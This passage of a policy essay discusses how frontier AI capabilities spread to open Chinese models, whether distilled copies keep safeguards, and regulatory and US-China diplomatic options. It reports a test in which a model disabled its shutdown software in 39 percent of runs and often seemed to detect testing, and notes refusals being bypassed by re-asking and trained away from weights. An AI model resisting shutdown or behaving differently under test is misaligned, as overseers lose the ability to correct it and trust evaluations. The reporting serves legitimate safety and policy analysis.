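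Leading models have since taken over a simulated network with much stronger defences. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router fault made the attack easier than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, defenders have until about the middle of 2027 to prepare, or less time if the lag is measured from September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

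Some hacking skills have already spread. In November, the Israeli company A Security tested how well models could find flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in each run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security sells AI security products and tested the models only inside its own system. The test covered common kinds of web flaws, and finding those is much easier than taking over a defended network.

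The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than its general benchmark scores suggested it would. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's software blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so anyone copying the model would collect few examples of such help. If this is right, safeguards on a leader's model indirectly reach the copies by keeping examples of the most dangerous skills out of the followers' training data. But Kratsios's accusation is not proof, and Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking. A follower could also learn these skills through its own reinforcement learning.

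### Whether copies keep the safeguards

Developers protect a model from misuse by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running separate software that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. A follower that distils the model doesn't get that software. Its copy might learn some refusals if they appear among the answers the follower collects, but the follower has good reason to delete them, since a refusal doesn't teach a model how to solve the problem. Anyone who downloads the copy's weights can then train away any remaining refusals.

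Anthropic warned in February that models distilled without permission were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but Anthropic was describing its competitors, and it published no test of their models to support the warning.

Independent tests give better evidence that open models have weak safeguards, whatever the cause. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. Neither test compared these safeguards with those of American models, because the testers had switched off the American safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

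DeepSeek also commissioned outside testing of its model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It agreed the fee in advance and gave up any right to change or veto the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), Concordia found that the model was safer than the previous version but that its protections were fragile when users tried to get round them.

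Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested V4.1 Flash for the risk that it would resist human control, without taking money from DeepSeek. The Straits Times reported that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests in which it was warned of the shutdown. The rate fell to 2 percent when testers told it to allow the shutdown. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several tests, but Fangcun cautioned that it often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

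These tests show that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards from one version to the next, but not whether distillation removes safeguards. To find out, researchers would have to give the same harmful requests to a teacher model, its student, and a similar model that wasn't distilled from that teacher, then compare the student's responses with those of the other two.

### Tools that could reach followers

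**Publication limits.** Governments could restrict the publication of new techniques, but companies already keep most of theirs secret for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues observe that techniques now spread mainly when staff change employers, somebody leaks them, or another company makes the same discovery. A ban on publication would prevent none of these and would make it harder for outside researchers to build on safety work.

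Protecting model weights prevents the fastest kind of copying, in which a spy steals the finished model. The leader's government can require this protection without anyone else's agreement. It is probably the strongest case for regulating leaders, even for someone who accepts the futility objection, because the rule's purpose is to prevent copying. But it has no effect on a follower that trains its own model.

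A developer can check who its customers are and reserve dangerous capabilities for people it trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This keeps those capabilities from criminals and from companies that want to distil them. The main weakness is that followers can turn to whichever leading company has the weakest controls, so a rule would have to bind all the leading companies. Restricting access also denies the capabilities to many honest defenders, such as a small hospital's security staff.

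A government can regulate foreign models when companies sell or host them on its territory. It could, for example, forbid cloud providers to offer any model that hasn't passed a safety test, wherever the developer is. The same test would apply to OpenAI and DeepSeek, so customers at home could not avoid it by choosing a Chinese model from a local provider. Pilz and colleagues also suggest that cloud providers check their customers' identities and shut down models that are causing harm. Amazon has cut off a service before, when it stopped hosting Parler, a far-right social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

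Hosting rules would work well on businesses but badly on criminals, who can run a downloaded model on their own machines or rent machines abroad. At the price AISI gave for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a long simulated attack costs little more than a dollar, so a criminal wouldn't need a large cluster that a cloud provider might notice.

**Agreements between states.** A treaty could require the follower to test a model or hold back its weights. None of the other tools does this outside the leader's territory. But each government would have to trust the other or find a way to check compliance. Toner thinks features built into AI chips might eventually help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work.

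### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments are a long way from such a treaty. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both sides said they would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was reluctant to share much, because America was at least a year ahead. Most measured estimates of the gap are shorter than a year.

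On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States announced its new restrictions on Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

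Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, but its scope and operation were still unclear. This was vaguer than their September announcement. Bessent said the leaders also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

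None of this would have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights. But a working incident channel could help defenders by letting one government warn the other about a dangerous model before it spread. Trump seems unlikely to go much further. He told APEC leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

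### What China requires of its developers

China already regulates its AI companies, but mostly to control what they offer the Chinese public. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must use lawfully obtained training data and keep its model from producing content that Beijing forbids. It must also pass a security assessment before launching a public service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

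The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't govern what a foreigner does with weights downloaded from a Chinese developer, and a model can satisfy the censors and still help with a cyberattack. Kimi K3's behaviour in CAISI's tests suggests that Chinese regulation did not fill the gap left by American rules.

Beijing could change this without a treaty by requiring every developer to pass an independent test like Concordia's before publishing a powerful model's weights. It would have security reasons to, since criminals could use the same models against Chinese companies. But Xi has promoted open-source AI to developing countries as an alternative to costly Western systems, and a strict test would sometimes hold back the models he wants them to adopt.
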